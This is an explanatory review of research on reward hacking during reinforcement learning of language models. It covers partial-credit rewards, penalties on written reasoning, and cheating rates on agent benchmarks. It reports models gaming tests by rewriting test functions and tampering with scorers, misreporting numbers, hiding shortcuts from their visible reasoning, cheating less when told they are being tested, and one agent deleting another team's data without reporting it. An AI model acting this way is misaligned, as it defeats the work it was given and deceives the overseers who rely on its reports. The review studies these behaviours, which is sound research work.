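Partial credit might discourage cheating, since a model that earns something for an honest attempt has less to gain by cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. They compared a reward that gave credit only for passing every test with one that gave credit in proportion to the tests passed.

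Hacking became common slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The delay came after the first hack, which appeared no later than with the other reward. By the end, the models hacked at nearly the same level with either reward, and those with partial credit were only slightly better at solving problems honestly.

Wong and colleagues' explanation is that partial credit raises the average group reward that GRPO compares each answer against, so a hack exceeds that average by less. Consistent with this explanation, the first 50 hacks got a smaller boost on average with partial credit.

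But a higher average may not be enough, because the algorithm also divides each answer's lead over the average by the spread of rewards in the group. The table shows three invented groups of 16 answers, each with one hack that scores 1.

| Scores of the other 15 answers | Group average | Hack's lead | Lead divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0, as with full credit only | 0.06 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
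| All 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 3.9 |
| Five each at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.6 |

If every honest attempt gets the same partial credit, the division cancels the whole benefit. The hack's advantage shrinks only when some honest attempts score better than others. Partial credit can therefore slow the spread of a hack that earns full marks, but training still reinforces the hack because it scores highest in the group.

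The experiment is good evidence against relying on partial credit in this setting, which had one small model and a trick that passed every test. Partial credit might work better against a trick that passes only some tests. It also made answers suddenly grow until they hit the length limit in two runs, one of them without the loophole. This never happened with full credit only. Wu and colleagues also found little benefit from partial credit for travel plans, although their models had no such trick to exploit.

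### A penalty on written reasoning

If cheating still earns reward, a designer can try to penalise it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model about to take a shortcut often mentions it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

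A penalty of this kind responds to visible signs of a shortcut. The model can avoid showing those signs by doing the task properly, or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 1, and the grader detects 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions but only 20% of those it doesn't. A shortcut then earns 0.1 on average if the model mentions it and 0.8 if it doesn't. If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, it earns 0.3 on average, so training favours unmentioned shortcuts over honest work.

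*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% fall was in the frequency of words related to hacking, which on its own would have suggested that the penalty was working well. Over the same period, however, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, there were 1,260 at the end, 459 of them silent. The number of openly discussed hacks would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to 801.

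In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the use of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write less about its shortcuts, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, because hacking can also increase during training without any penalty. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

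Other companies have made similar mistakes with less obvious damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs in which the language models grading OpenAI's recent models could see those models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic has also graded reasoning by accident. The damage may be less obvious in such cases because a grader that merely sees the reasoning puts less pressure on it than a penalty aimed at shortcuts does. Applying both to the same model would test this directly.

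### Lower rates in the newest models

The newest models from some developers now rarely cheat, at least in one set of tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it.

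The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from the same test that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA published in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
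| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, out of 20 tested. The order among those seven means little, because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios and behavior in a single scenario could change the order. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and one that cheated in only a fifth of its attempts at that scenario would score 0.8%. The gap between these seven models and the worst two is far too large for one scenario to explain.

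Tests of finished models can't show whether changes to the reward, the training data or the environments reduced the cheating, because developers change many things between one model and the next.

Anthropic has worked on the problem, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026), but the Gray Swan scores don't show how much that work contributed. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found a milder effect. Its models, versions of GPT-OSS and Kimi, reliably learned to cheat on their training tasks and also cheated on some new ones, including a chess test. But they sometimes ignored obvious shortcuts, and the researchers saw basically no misbehaviour beyond reward hacking.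 How far the habit spreads therefore seems to depend on the model and how it is trained.

### Rates that depend on the test

Other tests had less favourable results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. The rate of cheating could still be low, since a model that cheats once counts the same as one that cheats every time.

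The ranking of models can also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 score the same on Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found cheating rates of about 10% and 30%, respectively, on a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks containing a shortcut planted to tempt the model. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to spot. At first peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged it, but then found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

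Fable 5.2 also cheated less when its prompt mentioned the test. In one honeypot, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If a model can detect that it is in a benchmark, the benchmark could therefore understate how often it cheats in ordinary use. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, and the added line was a much stronger hint than most tests give. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with a weak grader, by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed.

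Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% cheated.

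The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments are strong evidence that examples spread cheating between agents while they work. They don't show that penalties fail in training, because a rejection in the record is only text the agent reads and doesn't change the model.

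*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into Terminal Bench, a set of coding and command-line tasks, to make hacking rates easier to compare. A program can then identify the hacks without human inspectors or language-model judges, both of which can be unreliable. This measures the planted hacks well, but a model that has learned to avoid them could still use a trick that nobody planted.

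### Models that reason about the grader

A model may avoid cheating because it is trying to do the task or because it expects to be caught. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, reported with OpenAI that reinforcement learning that improves skills such as coding also increases models' reasoning about what the grader rewards. This reasoning is one sign of reward-seeking, in which a model works towards a high score rather than the purpose of the task.

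OpenAI gives an example from a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. The model considers whether hidden tests might run after it submits its answer and catch what it has done. If it predicts that they would, it may behave well, but only because of that prediction. Hidden tests could therefore reduce measured cheating without reducing the model's tendency to seek the reward. That tendency would lead to cheating only on tasks where the model expects no check.

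Written reasoning is one of the few ways to tell these motives apart, and the Google run shows that a penalty can make it less informative. Another approach is to measure what training encourages. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to quantify the pressures that make a trait, such as cheating, more or less common during training. People currently debate those pressures mostly in qualitative terms.

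A calculation shows why numbers would help. Suppose again that an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, a successful cheat earns 1, and the penalty for a detected cheat is 1.

| Cheats detected | Average reward for cheating | Advantage over honest work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| 25% | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Each improvement in detection reduces the advantage of cheating by the same amount, but cheating remains the better choice until the grader catches more than 70% of cheats. The first two improvements might only delay the spread of cheating, so a developer who looked only at the final rate of cheating could conclude that better detection was useless and stop improving it just before it began to work. The calculation assumes that the detection rate stays fixed. If the model learns to hide its cheats, a grader that catches 75% of them at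 the start of training may soon catch too few to make honesty the better choice.
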